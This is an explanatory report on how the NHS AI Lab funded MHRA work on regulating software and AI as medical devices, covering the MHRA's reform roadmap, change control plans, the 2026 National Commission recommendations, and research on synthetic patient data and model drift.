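# The NHS AI Lab's support for MHRA regulation of software and AI as a medical device

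## What are the NHS AI Lab and the MHRA, and why did one pay the other?

The NHS AI Lab was a national programme to speed up the safe use of artificial intelligence in health and care in England. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) and the NHS in England launched it in 2019, and it ran for about five years. Most of its money went to companies and research teams with AI products to develop and test. A smaller part went to regulators, including the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. The Lab paid for MHRA work on artificial patient data and on incident reporting. In October 2023 it also gave the agency £1 million for AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers and regulators test how the rules work on real AI products.

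The MHRA is an executive agency of DHSC, so these payments moved public money between bodies within the department's remit. The legal requirements for companies that want to sell medical software help explain the reason for the payments.

### When software counts as a medical device

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices, including software. The MHRA's *Chapter 10*, part of a consultation on reforming the regulations, acknowledged that they contain few provisions aimed at software or AI. Software is therefore subject to the same general rules as devices such as hip implants. A medical device is any instrument, software or other article that its maker intends for use on people for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators call software with its own medical purpose "software as a medical device", and the subset that uses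 AI "AI as a medical device".

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its "intended purpose", which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, who should use it and on whom. Regulators look for this in the labelling, the instructions and the advertising. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives two examples of an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The first is sold as a way to reduce paperwork. It summarises the conversation, and the clinician corrects the summary before it goes into the patient's record. This scribe is not a medical device. The second has identical functions, but it is a medical device because the company selling it claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

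A disclaimer does not stop a product from being a medical device. A scribe that offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses is a device even if its maker warns users that the feature does not replace ordinary diagnosis. Using a large language model does not by itself determine whether a scribe is a device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess this whenever they change the product, because a new feature can turn a typing aid into a device.

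A product that qualifies then needs a risk class: I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. The criteria still come from an old EU directive, 93/42/EEC. Two of its rules matter most for scribes and similar software. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if it monitors changes that could put the patient in immediate danger. Software that no other rule covers is class I. Diagnosis counts as "direct" if the software makes the diagnosis itself, if it supplies decisive information for the diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. A scribe that works out the probability of a disease from the conversation, for clinicians to rely on when they choose a treatment, would be class IIa.

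The class matters because a manufacturer needs a certificate from an outside organisation for any device in class IIa or above. In Great Britain, the certificate comes from an approved body, which the MHRA has designated to assess whether devices meet the legal requirements. (Northern Ireland follows EU device law.) Much medical AI is likely to raise the question of whether a certificate is needed. In a paper for its own board, the MHRA (2022) estimated from surveys it called tentative that about 80 per cent of the UK market for AI in health and social care was in diagnostics or triage.

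Manufacturers of devices in every class must document before sale that their devices are safe enough for the people they are meant for, under normal conditions of use. DHSC's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) explains that this general requirement also has to cover two problems typical of AI: a model may work less well on patients unlike those in its training data, and it may be biased against some groups. Manufacturers must also register the product with the MHRA and run a quality management system. After sale, they must collect and review information about how the device performs (post-market surveillance) and report safety incidents directly to the MHRA.

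The 2002 rules apply to AI, but in general terms. Developers have to work out for themselves what counts as enough evidence for a model, or how much an update can change it before it needs a new assessment. The MHRA has set out to answer such questions, mostly through guidance, in a set of planned reforms called the Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme.

### The Lab and its shrinking budget

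Matt Hancock, then health secretary, launched the Lab in August 2019 with a promise of £250 million. But DHSC's contract for the Lab's evaluation, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), puts the launch in 2020, and the department's major-projects data give a start date of 1 July 2020. Most likely the Lab was announced in 2019 and the programme formally began in 2020.

In the same contract, DHSC describes the Lab as the centre of expertise for AI in both the department and NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England. The Lab had five parts. The AI in Health and Care Award, by far the largest, gave grants to develop and test promising products. An imaging programme worked to get AI for scans into hospitals, and an ethics programme looked at how AI might widen health inequalities. A unit called Skunkworks finished 20 short experimental projects before it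 closed in 2022. The fifth part, the policy and regulation programme, dealt with the MHRA.

It is unclear when the Lab ended, just as it is unclear when it began. The approved end date was 31 March 2024, but by then DHSC was seeking approval for another twelve months to complete delivery and evaluation. NHS England now labels the ethics programme as completed on its web pages. Yet in March 2025 DHSC signed a contract worth £95,806 before tax with the Royal Surrey hospital trust, under the heading "AI Labs Programme", for work that began the following month (DHSC, 2025). The Lab seems to have wound down over 2024 and 2025, with a few pieces of work continuing.

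At least five figures for the Lab's budget are in circulation, and they do not all count the same thing.

Ministers announced £250 million for the Lab, but it never had that much to spend. Arden & GEM, an NHS support unit that worked on the evaluation, gives £143.5 million as the revised figure after a government spending review. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, a comparison of three national programmes, gives the same figure.

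NHS England gave a slightly lower total of £139 million in May 2024, including £14.5 million for the financial year 2024/25, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). DHSC's major-projects data for March 2024 list £160 million. That figure is a "whole life cost", approved in advance, from a column that also includes costs outside government. The department notes that the spending review had already reduced it.

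The £170 million figure does not match the others. It comes from *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, a notice from the University of Edinburgh, whose researchers led the evaluation. The notice gives it as the amount with which DHSC launched the Lab, which cannot be right as it stands because the launch figure was £250 million. It may be a budget from some stage between the announcement and the later cuts, but the university does not explain it. The best figure for what the Lab actually had to spend is £143.5 million, and £139 million is nearly as good.

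Little of the Lab's money was available for regulation, whichever total is used. Digital Health News reported that £113 million of the £139 million went to the AI Award, spread over 83 projects. (DHSC's contract lists 86 projects, with over £102 million invested and £123 million committed.) By the news outlet's figures, about £26 million remained for everything else: imaging, ethics, Skunkworks and all the work with regulators.

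### Why an adoption programme paid a regulator

NHS England explained on the Lab's regulation page that people often see regulation as a burden, and that the Lab wanted them to see it as "an enabler of safe innovation". The Lab would therefore fund work to help regulators and innovators deal with each other, so that innovators could "understand exactly what it is they need to do and when". It also wanted patients and clinicians to have more confidence in the AI products that met regulatory requirements.

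The Lab had a practical reason to pay the MHRA. It was spending over £100 million on AI products, and a product stuck in the regulatory process helps no patients. Developers had to satisfy several regulators, none of which oversaw the whole life of a product. Some of the Lab's grants would have been wasted if the companies it funded could not get through that process.

The MHRA's funding probably mattered too. Drug companies pay fees that cover the full cost of regulating medicines. For devices, the MHRA reported in *The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) that DHSC was the main funder of regulation and that fees brought in only about 10 per cent of the revenue. A rush of new AI devices would therefore bring the MHRA much more work but little more income. It needed government money to develop new methods for judging AI, and the Lab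 had a budget for AI.

One-off project money is a poor way to fund a regulator, though. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises government on rules for new technology, recommended a long-term funding commitment to the MHRA for AI devices. The government accepted this "in principle" in March 2025, but its reply fell some way short of what the council had asked for. The only sum DHSC named in the reply was the Lab's £1 million for the AI Airlock pilot, and it said elsewhere that the MHRA was expanding its AI capacity "within existing resources".

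It is also awkward that a programme for promoting AI paid the body that regulates it. The published descriptions partly ease this concern, because the money went on data, advice, reporting systems and a test scheme, and nothing in them gives the Lab a say in whether a particular product reaches the market.

### What the Lab paid for

Five pieces of work that involved the MHRA have the Lab's money documented behind them.

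| Work | Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | After June 2020; exact start not found | Make more artificial patient datasets for training and checking algorithms, and work out a regulatory route for using them | No figure found |
| Yellow Card reform and signal detection | Start not found | Extend the MHRA's incident reporting to software and AI, and research AI methods for spotting safety problems | No figure found |
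| Joint review of research, led by the Health Research Authority | Start not found | Simplify and coordinate the review of AI and data-driven devices | No figure found |
| AI and Digital Regulations Service (earlier the Multi-Agency Advisory Service) | Launched June 2023 | Give developers and NHS buyers one place for regulatory advice | No figure found |
| AI Airlock | October 2023 | Pilot a regulatory sandbox for AI devices | £1 million |

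The gaps in the last column limit what anyone can conclude about value for money. The missing sums may have been published in MHRA accounts or in answers to parliamentary questions. The documented total is £1 million, or about 0.7 per cent of the Lab's revised budget, and the true total must be higher by an unknown amount.

The joint review project dealt with the permission developers need for research before a device reaches the market. They must do this research, on patients or their data, to show that a product works. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees that permission in England, while the MHRA makes its own decisions on clinical investigations of devices. NHS England described three strands of work. In the first, the HRA was to streamline its review of AI and data-driven research and replace the ageing technology behind its application forms. In the second, it was to work with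 the MHRA to design a single coordinated process for reviewing AI devices. In the third, it was to speed up decisions on research that uses confidential patient information without consent, an area overseen by the Confidentiality Advisory Group, and make the approved studies easier for the public to see. Only the second strand counts as support for the MHRA, because the other two concern only the HRA's own work.

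The AI and Digital Regulations Service is the most visible item on the list. Four bodies run it: the MHRA, the HRA, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth using. According to NICE, developers and NHS organisations had complained that the regulatory system was complicated to navigate. In response, the service gathers the four bodies' rules on one website. *One-stop-shop for AI and digital regulations for health and social care launched*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that it also offers access to specialists at each body. The guidance helps developers work out, for example, whether they need a clinical investigation, how to write up clinical evidence, and how to register a device with the MHRA. It was still online in 2026.

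It is harder to say how users benefited from the service. NICE published favourable comments, but they date from the launch. Haris Shuaib, who leads clinical scientific computing at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, called the service "an incredible resource" for a job that had been "challenging and risky". Suraj Menon, a consultant radiologist, said it gave him confidence that the products he used met high safety standards. Menon's comment somewhat overstates the service's role, since it explains the rules but does not check whether any product meets them.

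It is slightly unclear who paid the £1 million for AI Airlock. DHSC stated in 2025 that the Lab had provided it, and WiredGov's *MHRA publishes its strategic approach to artificial intelligence* also names the Lab as a source of funding. However, when the MHRA announced the scheme on 30 October 2023, it credited DHSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The announcement does not specify whether the second department added money beyond the £1 million or contributed in some other way.

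Other funders supported some of the MHRA's work on software and AI in the same years. The agency's first synthetic data project, which ended in June 2020, used money from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a separate government fund for regulators. According to the MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*, the same fund supported research with Brunel University on medical algorithms that keep changing after sale. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, is funding a three-year project on digital mental health tools.

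## What was the Change Programme meant to change, and what has it delivered?

The MHRA published its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme* on 16 September 2021, promising "bold change" in the regulation of medical software. *New MHRA roadmap for Software and AI as a medical device*, by the law firm CMS, points out that the agency did not explain how it would make this change. The MHRA did so on 17 October 2022 in its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap* (last updated in June 2023), which divides the work into eleven work packages. Eight deal with medical software in general and three with the additional problems of AI.

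Three of the eleven packages (6, 7 and 8) have no deliverables of their own, because the MHRA spread their content over the others. Package 8, for instance, was about mobile health and apps. The remaining eight packages contain 33 deliverables. Eighteen of these are guidance documents, and five involve secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing Act. The rest are statements of principle, work on technical standards, experiments and changes to procedures.

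The MHRA can write guidance by itself, so most of the programme did not have to wait for Parliament. But guidance can only explain duties that the law already imposes. It cannot move a product into a higher risk class or create a new route to market. Most of the programme's practical effect depends on the five legislative items, which could make such changes. They cover risk classes, early market access, the basic safety requirements, software updates and cybersecurity.

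### The problems on the list

The MHRA began with the question of what counts as a device. It planned guidance on how to distinguish medical software from wellbeing apps, and on software that hospitals write for their own use. It also wanted manufacturers to write better intended purposes, and warned them against "hydra devices", which have many specific purposes and no overarching one. Another difficulty was deciding who counts as the manufacturer. If a programmer publishes code for anyone to use and a company then modifies it into a medical device, the company may take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

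The agency said the 2002 regulations do not classify software in proportion to the risk it poses. It proposed new classification rules closer to those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group through which national regulators coordinate. It also proposed to explore an "airlock process" for products that meet a serious unmet need but whose makers struggle to gather evidence before sale. Such products could go on the market early for a limited period, under close monitoring, with set criteria for entering and leaving the scheme.

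In the package on evidence before sale, the MHRA wanted to update the basic safety requirements, which came from the old EU directive. It also wanted to settle whether a company that tests its software on old patient records has to notify the agency of a clinical investigation. Further guidance would deal with users misreading the software's output, a risk that manufacturers often left out of their evidence.

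For devices already on sale, the MHRA wanted more and better reports of harm, and clearer rules for updates. Its cybersecurity package covered software that hospitals continue to run after the company stops supporting it. The MHRA planned to set legal requirements on security and to issue guidance for hospitals using such products.

AI Rigour, one of the three AI packages, covers how a manufacturer can show that a model is safe and works as intended. It includes experiments with synthetic data and guidance on bias, which the MHRA separated into uneven performance between groups of patients, data taken out of context, and products that do not suit the communities using them. Project Glass Box, another of the three, deals with models whose reasoning people cannot follow. For these models, the MHRA sensibly held that the performance of the clinician and the model together matters, not just the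 model's score.

Project Ship of Theseus is about whether a model is still the approved device after many updates. It is named after the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced one by one. The MHRA described four cases. A static model never changes, but its performance can decline as patients and hospitals change. A batch-trained model gets periodic updates, much like ordinary software. An individualised model adapts to one patient and so resembles a custom-made device. A continuously learning model changes with every new piece of data, so it is the hardest to regulate because there is no fixed version to assess. The same package includes experiments on drift.

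### How a predetermined change control plan would work

The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) was the MHRA's main way of handling updates. A manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, and once the regulator or approved body has agreed to them, it can make them without a new review each time. The roadmap describes two likely components of the plan, a "pre-specification" that lists the permitted changes and an "algorithm change protocol" that sets out how to make and check them. The plan also defines performance bands, and the manufacturer does not have to report a change to the MHRA or the approved body as long as the updated device stays within them.

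In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays of adults, and wants to retrain it every six months. The only change its pre-specification allows is retraining on new X-rays of adults. Its protocol requires the company to test each new version on 2,000 X-rays not used in training, 400 from patients with cancer and 1,600 from patients without. The bands require the software to find at least 90 per cent of the cancers and to clear at least 86 per cent of the patients without cancer.

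| Version | Cancers found, of 400 | Patients correctly cleared, of 1,600 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 368 (92%) | 1,408 (88%) | Sells it under the agreed plan |
| Spring retraining | 372 (93%) | 1,424 (89%) | Releases it and keeps a record, with no report |
| Autumn retraining | 376 (94%) | 1,328 (83%) | Reports it, because too few patients are cleared |
| Version for children | Any result | Any result | Seeks a new assessment, because the plan covers only adults |

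The autumn version finds more cancers than any other, but it also raises 272 false alarms, compared with 192 for the certified version. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms is a clinical judgement, and the bands prevent the company from making it alone. The version for children falls outside the plan, however well it scores, because it changes the intended purpose.

The plan works only if its bands are well chosen. Suppose that 100 of the 400 cancer X-rays came from portable machines. The certified version found 92 of those cancers, but the spring version finds only 84. It makes up for this by finding 288 of 300 on the other machines, so its total is still 372 and the company releases it without a report. Patients too ill to leave their beds, who are X-rayed with portable machines, now get a worse product. A careful plan would set a separate band for them.

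Chance also affects test results. With 400 cancers in the test, a version whose true detection rate had fallen to 89 per cent would still score 90 per cent or more over a quarter of the time. A larger test set makes this less likely but costs more. The plan also has to specify what each new version is compared with. If it allowed each version to be two percentage points worse than the one before, detection could fall from 92 to 86 per cent in three updates, with no report at any stage.

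The MHRA knew that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) might not suit AI models that are biased or hard to interpret, and it planned a separate review of the question. Similar concerns came up in March 2026 at a meeting of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body the MHRA had set up the year before. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that commissioners asked what performance data regulators would see under a PCCP, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They agreed on the need to consider how monitoring after sale fits into the plans.

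The MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts had already announced five guiding principles for PCCPs in late 2023, which are listed in McDermott Will & Emery's *AI In Healthcare Resource Center*. The second phase of AI Airlock tested PCCPs again because the pilot had found them "critical and unresolved", according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. At the March meeting the agency discussed some manufacturers' experiences with the plans and its ambitions to use them more widely. The legislation it had promised for them was still not in place.

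### What had come out by late 2026

When the MHRA published the roadmap in mid-October 2022, its first deadline was less than eleven weeks away. It intended to publish first drafts of five deliverables by the end of that year: guidance on writing an intended purpose, a review of how the agency detects safety problems with software, a paper linking good machine learning practice to the legal requirements, guidance on bias, and a paper on models that change.

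The roadmap is a poor record of what happened next. The June 2023 version still gives the end of 2022 as the intended date for those drafts, almost six months after that date had passed. It marks only one of the 33 deliverables as delivered: ten principles of good machine learning practice, which the MHRA published with the American and Canadian regulators in October 2021, a year before the roadmap existed. The agency may not have kept the list up to date, so some unmarked documents may have been published.

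The MHRA did continue to publish guidance. Besides the PCCP principles, it issued advice on when digital mental health products count as devices and which risk class they fall into, and in 2026 it issued guidance on ambient scribes. Each provides, for one type of product, the guidance that the roadmap promised for software as a whole. This is useful to companies that make scribes or therapy apps, but other developers have to reason by analogy. On its general page about medical software, the MHRA still treats the programme as work in progress and says it will update existing guidance as it works through the roadmap.

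Legislation has been slower. A law on post-market surveillance took effect in 2025, but the rules on what manufacturers must do before sale were only draft legislation in 2026. Manufacturers were still using the old EU risk classes, four years after the MHRA wrote that these do not match the risks of software.

Meanwhile, the government had also been responding to proposals from the Regulatory Horizons Council. *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025), from the health technology news site HTN, reported the government's response in March 2025. Accepting a recommendation did not always lead to a change. The council wanted manufacturers to be required to provide evidence that they had dealt with bias and with poor performance on new groups of patients. DHSC accepted this on the grounds that the general safety requirements already cover such risks. That may be legally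 correct, but it did not clarify for developers how much evidence is enough.

### The National Commission returns to the unfinished work

The National Commission began work in September 2025, four years after the MHRA announced the Change Programme. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as deputy. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including through polling and a call for evidence, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). In workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, 78 members of the public discussed the subject in more depth.

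HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance standards. Sixty-one per cent thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65 per cent wanted more done on surveillance after sale. These are opinions, not measurements of harm, but respondents gave them more than four years after the MHRA announced a programme to fix the framework.

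The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Several cover subjects that the roadmap had also listed. The table pairs these recommendations with the matching roadmap items.

| Roadmap | Commission |
|---|---|
| Clarify what counts as software as a medical device (package 1) | Update the definition of a medical device |
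| Match risk classes to the real risks of software (package 2) | Adopt a classification system that deals with the weaknesses of self-declared class I |
| Explore an "airlock process" for early market access (package 2) | Introduce staged authorisation |
| Write guidance on how people use software and AI (packages 3 and 10) | Write guidance on human factors in design and testing |
| Detect safety problems sooner (package 4) | Improve the Yellow Card scheme and require more regular performance reports |
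| Allow planned changes through PCCPs (packages 4 and 11) | Create clear ways to authorise changes in advance |

Class I devices need no certificate, so if a manufacturer puts its own product in class I, nobody outside the company checks it before it goes on sale. Many AI products are sold this way, and the commission concluded that some may need more oversight than registration. On updates, it said that models need regular maintenance to stay safe, and complained that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily". The MHRA had made nearly the same complaint in the roadmap. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates safety incidents in health care in England, welcomed the recommendation on human factors.

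Staged authorisation develops the airlock idea furthest. The MHRA compares it to learner drivers' L-plates, in that a new model would work under close supervision until fuller authorisation was justified. Deployment could start with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI. When commissioners discussed this kind of early access in March 2026, Denniston stressed that the proposals were meant to stimulate discussion and that nobody was actively developing them. Members insisted that early access should not reduce the manufacturer's own responsibilities.

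Other recommendations go beyond the roadmap. The commission wanted fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and publicly searchable safety information about individual devices. It also gave hospitals and clinicians a larger role, and recommended that contracts between manufacturers and providers state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility once a product is in use. The roadmap had discussed shared responsibility mainly in relation to cybersecurity.

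The recommendations also shift some of the burden of proof from before sale to after it. Flashman (2026) highlights this change, along with the financial penalties, in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The shift makes sense for products that perform differently from one hospital to the next. Haris Shuaib, who now runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in monitoring, but his point is hard to dispute. However, the shift also means relying more on surveillance, and the MHRA wrote in the roadmap that it received relatively few incident reports about software. Early access would be risky unless reporting improved first.

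The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after they were published. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out delivery priorities and first steps for every recommendation. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA opened applications on the same day for a third phase of AI Airlock, on surveillance after sale. Acceptance commits the government to a direction, but manufacturers' duties stay the same until the law or the guidance changes. The earlier reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council is a reason to read each acceptance closely.

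### How much of this was the Lab's doing?

The MHRA does not mention the NHS AI Lab in the roadmap. It credits support from "across government and the NHS", and names NICE, the Care Quality Commission and the Health Research Authority as its partners in the Multi-Agency Advisory Service. The Lab is indirectly connected to the reforms because it paid for that service, through which the MHRA meant to develop them.

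The Lab's other projects with the MHRA also resemble items on the roadmap. The Lab funded work on Yellow Card reporting, and package 4 includes a review of the same subject. It also funded synthetic data, which the MHRA planned to use in its experiments on bias. The joint review project with the Health Research Authority corresponds to the roadmap's joint guidance on research, and AI Airlock shares its name and the sandbox idea with the proposal in package 2. However, a similar subject does not prove who paid for a deliverable. The research with Brunel University on algorithms that change after sale would fit package 11 just as well, but the Regulators' Pioneer Fund paid for it.

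The Lab's influence on the Change Programme is even harder to trace. The Lab existed before the programme and worked within DHSC and NHS England, so its staff had opportunities to press for particular reforms. But the MHRA may equally have decided what it needed itself, with the Lab agreeing to pay for some of it. The Lab is documented as having funded projects alongside the programme, but there is no good reason to credit it with the programme as a whole.

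The University of Edinburgh's evaluators credited the Lab with contributing to regulation. They drew on 1,021 documents and 85 interviews, which is substantial evidence about the Lab in general. But only three interviews were with regulators, so the evaluation's evidence is much weaker on whether the money changed how the MHRA works.

The evaluators also found that responsibilities for AI were fragmented and that the rules kept changing. The Lab's advisory service could help developers with the fragmentation by putting the rules in one place, but it could do little about the changes. The Change Programme may have added to this second problem, since a company planning a product in 2023 had to allow for new risk classes and a new procedure for updates without knowing when either would arrive.

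The benefits of regulatory reform proved hard to measure. Evaluators can count the scans an AI product reads or the minutes it saves, but they cannot observe how long a company's approval would have taken under the old rule. A clearer rule also mostly helps companies that apply later, many of which never had a grant from the Lab. More fundamentally, the changes to pre-market law were still in draft in 2026, so they had not yet had any effect to measure.

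## Can synthetic data and drift tests help a regulator judge medical AI?

The MHRA's research on synthetic data is easier to assess than its legal reforms, because it has produced datasets and published results. Synthetic data are artificial records that reproduce the statistical properties of real ones. Puja Myles directs the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), the MHRA service that supplies anonymised GP records to researchers. She explains in *Meet the Trailblazer* (2025) that the research began after companies complained that they could not get enough good patient data to train and test AI devices. At one workshop, somebody asked whether synthetic data would be good enough where real data were unavailable. Nobody knew, so the MHRA applied to the Regulators' Pioneer Fund for money to find out.

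### Making an artificial patient

CPRD could base synthetic data on the real records in its Aurum database, which covered 27.5 million current and former patients by November 2019. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software* (2020), Tucker, Wang and colleagues used an extract of 122,328 patients aged over 16, with 23 variables that help predict heart disease and stroke. From these records they built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend directly on each other. For each variable, the network also holds the probability of every value, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it.

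A much simplified network might have an arrow from age to blood pressure and another from blood pressure to stroke. Suppose 25 per cent of real patients are over 65, 60 per cent of these have high blood pressure, and 8 per cent of all patients with high blood pressure have a stroke. To make a synthetic patient, the program uses the real rates to draw an age group, then blood pressure based on age, then stroke based on blood pressure. The chance of a record showing a patient over 65 with high blood pressure and a stroke is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.08, or 1.2 per cent. A larger network works the same way, with one term in the product for each variable.

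The method goes wrong if an arrow is missing. Suppose age also affects stroke directly. Of 15,000 older patients with high blood pressure, 12 per cent have a stroke, and of 15,000 younger ones, 4 per cent do. The average is still 8 per cent, so the network applies that rate to both groups. It produces about 1,200 strokes in each group, instead of 1,800 among the older patients and 600 among the younger ones. The total is right, but a good risk calculator tested on these records would seem to underestimate the danger to younger people.

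Gaps in the records are another difficulty. About 88 per cent of patients had no cholesterol reading, and deleting incomplete records changed the age distribution of the rest. Tucker and colleagues therefore tried treating "missing" as a separate value. In another version, they added six hidden variables to represent unrecorded influences.

### How close were the copies?

NHS England said on the Lab's regulation page that the synthetic data mimicked real data "so closely that it can be used to validate algorithms". The published results support only part of this claim.

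Comparing variables one at a time, Tucker and colleagues found no significant difference between real and synthetic data for any of the 18 categorical variables, such as smoking or diabetes. Age and body mass index differed in the largest samples, even at a significance threshold of 1 per cent, which is stricter than the usual 5 per cent.

Combinations of variables matched less well. The researchers tested every pair, trio and group of four, and found no significant difference for 75 per cent of pairs, 67 per cent of trios and 59 per cent of groups of four. If the real and synthetic populations had been the same, about 95 per cent should have passed. The researchers suggest that the network simplifies the relationships between variables, as in the example of the missing arrow. These mismatches matter because a medical AI model typically relies on many variables at once.

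They also trained three fairly simple prediction models on each kind of data. For predicting stroke, the curves showing how many cases a model catches at each level of false alarms had similar shapes. In a statistical test, the synthetic curves helped to predict the real ones. This is encouraging for developers who want to compare designs, but the Lab's claim was too strong, because the results do not establish that a particular device would score the same on synthetic patients as on real ones.

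The Lab does not seem to have paid for this method. Brunel University London's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund* page lists the 2020 paper among the outputs of its project with that fund. The MHRA's *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* also credits the fund with the first dataset, which covers cardiovascular disease. CPRD released that dataset, with 499,344 artificial patients, in June 2020 (CPRD, 2020). NHSX, the government unit that then housed the Lab, paid for a second dataset, which covers COVID-19. Of these, the COVID-19 dataset is the most likely to have received Lab money, although the MHRA's announcement names only NHSX.

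The Lab then funded a project to produce more datasets and set up a regulatory pathway for using them. The pathway was slow to appear, and the MHRA acknowledged in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) that the 2002 regulations and their guidance still did not define whether, how or where manufacturers could use synthetic data as evidence. Myles also found that a need for data "doesn’t immediately translate into demand and willingness to pay". By February 2025 her team had used another government grant to develop a platform that customers could license to generate their own synthetic data.

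### Adding patients the data lack

One of the two experiments in the Change Programme aimed to reduce bias by adding synthetic records for under-represented patients. The MHRA planned to try this method on at least two risk-prediction problems and compare it with the established techniques SMOTE and AdaSyn.

SMOTE creates new cases of a rare outcome by interpolation. It takes a patient with the outcome, picks a similar patient who also has it, and places a new patient at a random point on the line between them. With two invented stroke patients and a random fraction of 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

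| | Patient A | Patient B | New patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 70 | 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 63 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 140 | 160 | 140 + 0.3 × 20 = 146 |
| Stroke | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AdaSyn works similarly but creates more records where the rare cases are hard to tell from the common ones. Both techniques balance outcomes, so they can add many stroke patients without adding any from a neglected ethnic group.

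Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data*, tested an alternative called BayesBoost, which closely matches the MHRA's plan. They had presented an early version in 2021. BayesBoost first trains a model to predict a disease and picks out the patients with uncertain predictions, defined as a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If one ethnic group is more common among these patients than in the whole dataset, the data probably contain too few of its members. A Bayesian network then generates more patients like those with uncertain predictions.

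To check that this worked, the researchers deliberately distorted the ethnic mix of a dataset. Accuracy at predicting stroke fell from 79 to 60 per cent, and BayesBoost brought it back to about 75 per cent. SMOTE reached 72 per cent and AdaSyn 69 per cent. They then tried the techniques on data without any added distortion:

| Training data | Accuracy for stroke | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5% | 0.74 |
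| With BayesBoost, tripled in size | 83.0% | 0.73 |
| With SMOTE | 71.7% | 0.73 |
| With AdaSyn | 68.8% | 0.73 |

The last column is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a stroke than to one without. BayesBoost did not improve this probability. Accuracy is a poor guide when few patients have the disease, because a model can score well by predicting that nearly everyone is healthy. The accuracy figures also cover all patients together, so they do not show whether predictions improved for the groups with too few records.

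When the researchers chose the uncertain patients by a fairness measure instead, the largest BayesBoost dataset raised the share of strokes the model found from 30 to 82 per cent, but the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 37 to 20 per cent. Which model is better depends on what happens to a patient after an alert.

Another limitation is that the researchers used CPRD's own synthetic datasets as the "original" data in these experiments to avoid privacy problems, so they did not test the remedy for bias on real patient records.

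### When the patients change

The other experiment in the Change Programme studied drift, a change over time that can make a model perform worse. The MHRA planned to compare COVID-19 data, which had changed quickly, with cardiovascular data, which it assumed was more stable. A useful test should detect drift often in the COVID-19 data and rarely in the cardiovascular data.

Performance can fall even if the model recognises the disease as well as before. For example, a model might have 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 per cent of patients who have the disease, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning it clears 90 per cent of those who do not. A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, first when the disease is common and later when it is rare.

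| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 180 |
| False alerts | 900 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 16% |

The share of doctors' alerts that are false has risen from half to five in six. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) use "target drift" to mean a change in how common the outcome is.

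In "concept drift", the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. The AI and Digital Regulations Service gives the example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. A new variant then arrives with different symptoms. Suppose that 10 per cent of the hospital's patients still have the disease, but the model now detects only 60 per cent of them. It gives 600 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so 40 per cent of its alerts are correct. That share is higher than it was when the disease became rare. But the model now misses 400 patients, up from 100, compared with only 20 when the disease became rare. A regulator who looked only at the share of correct alerts would therefore worry more about the hospital where the disease became rare, even though the model misses fewer patients there.

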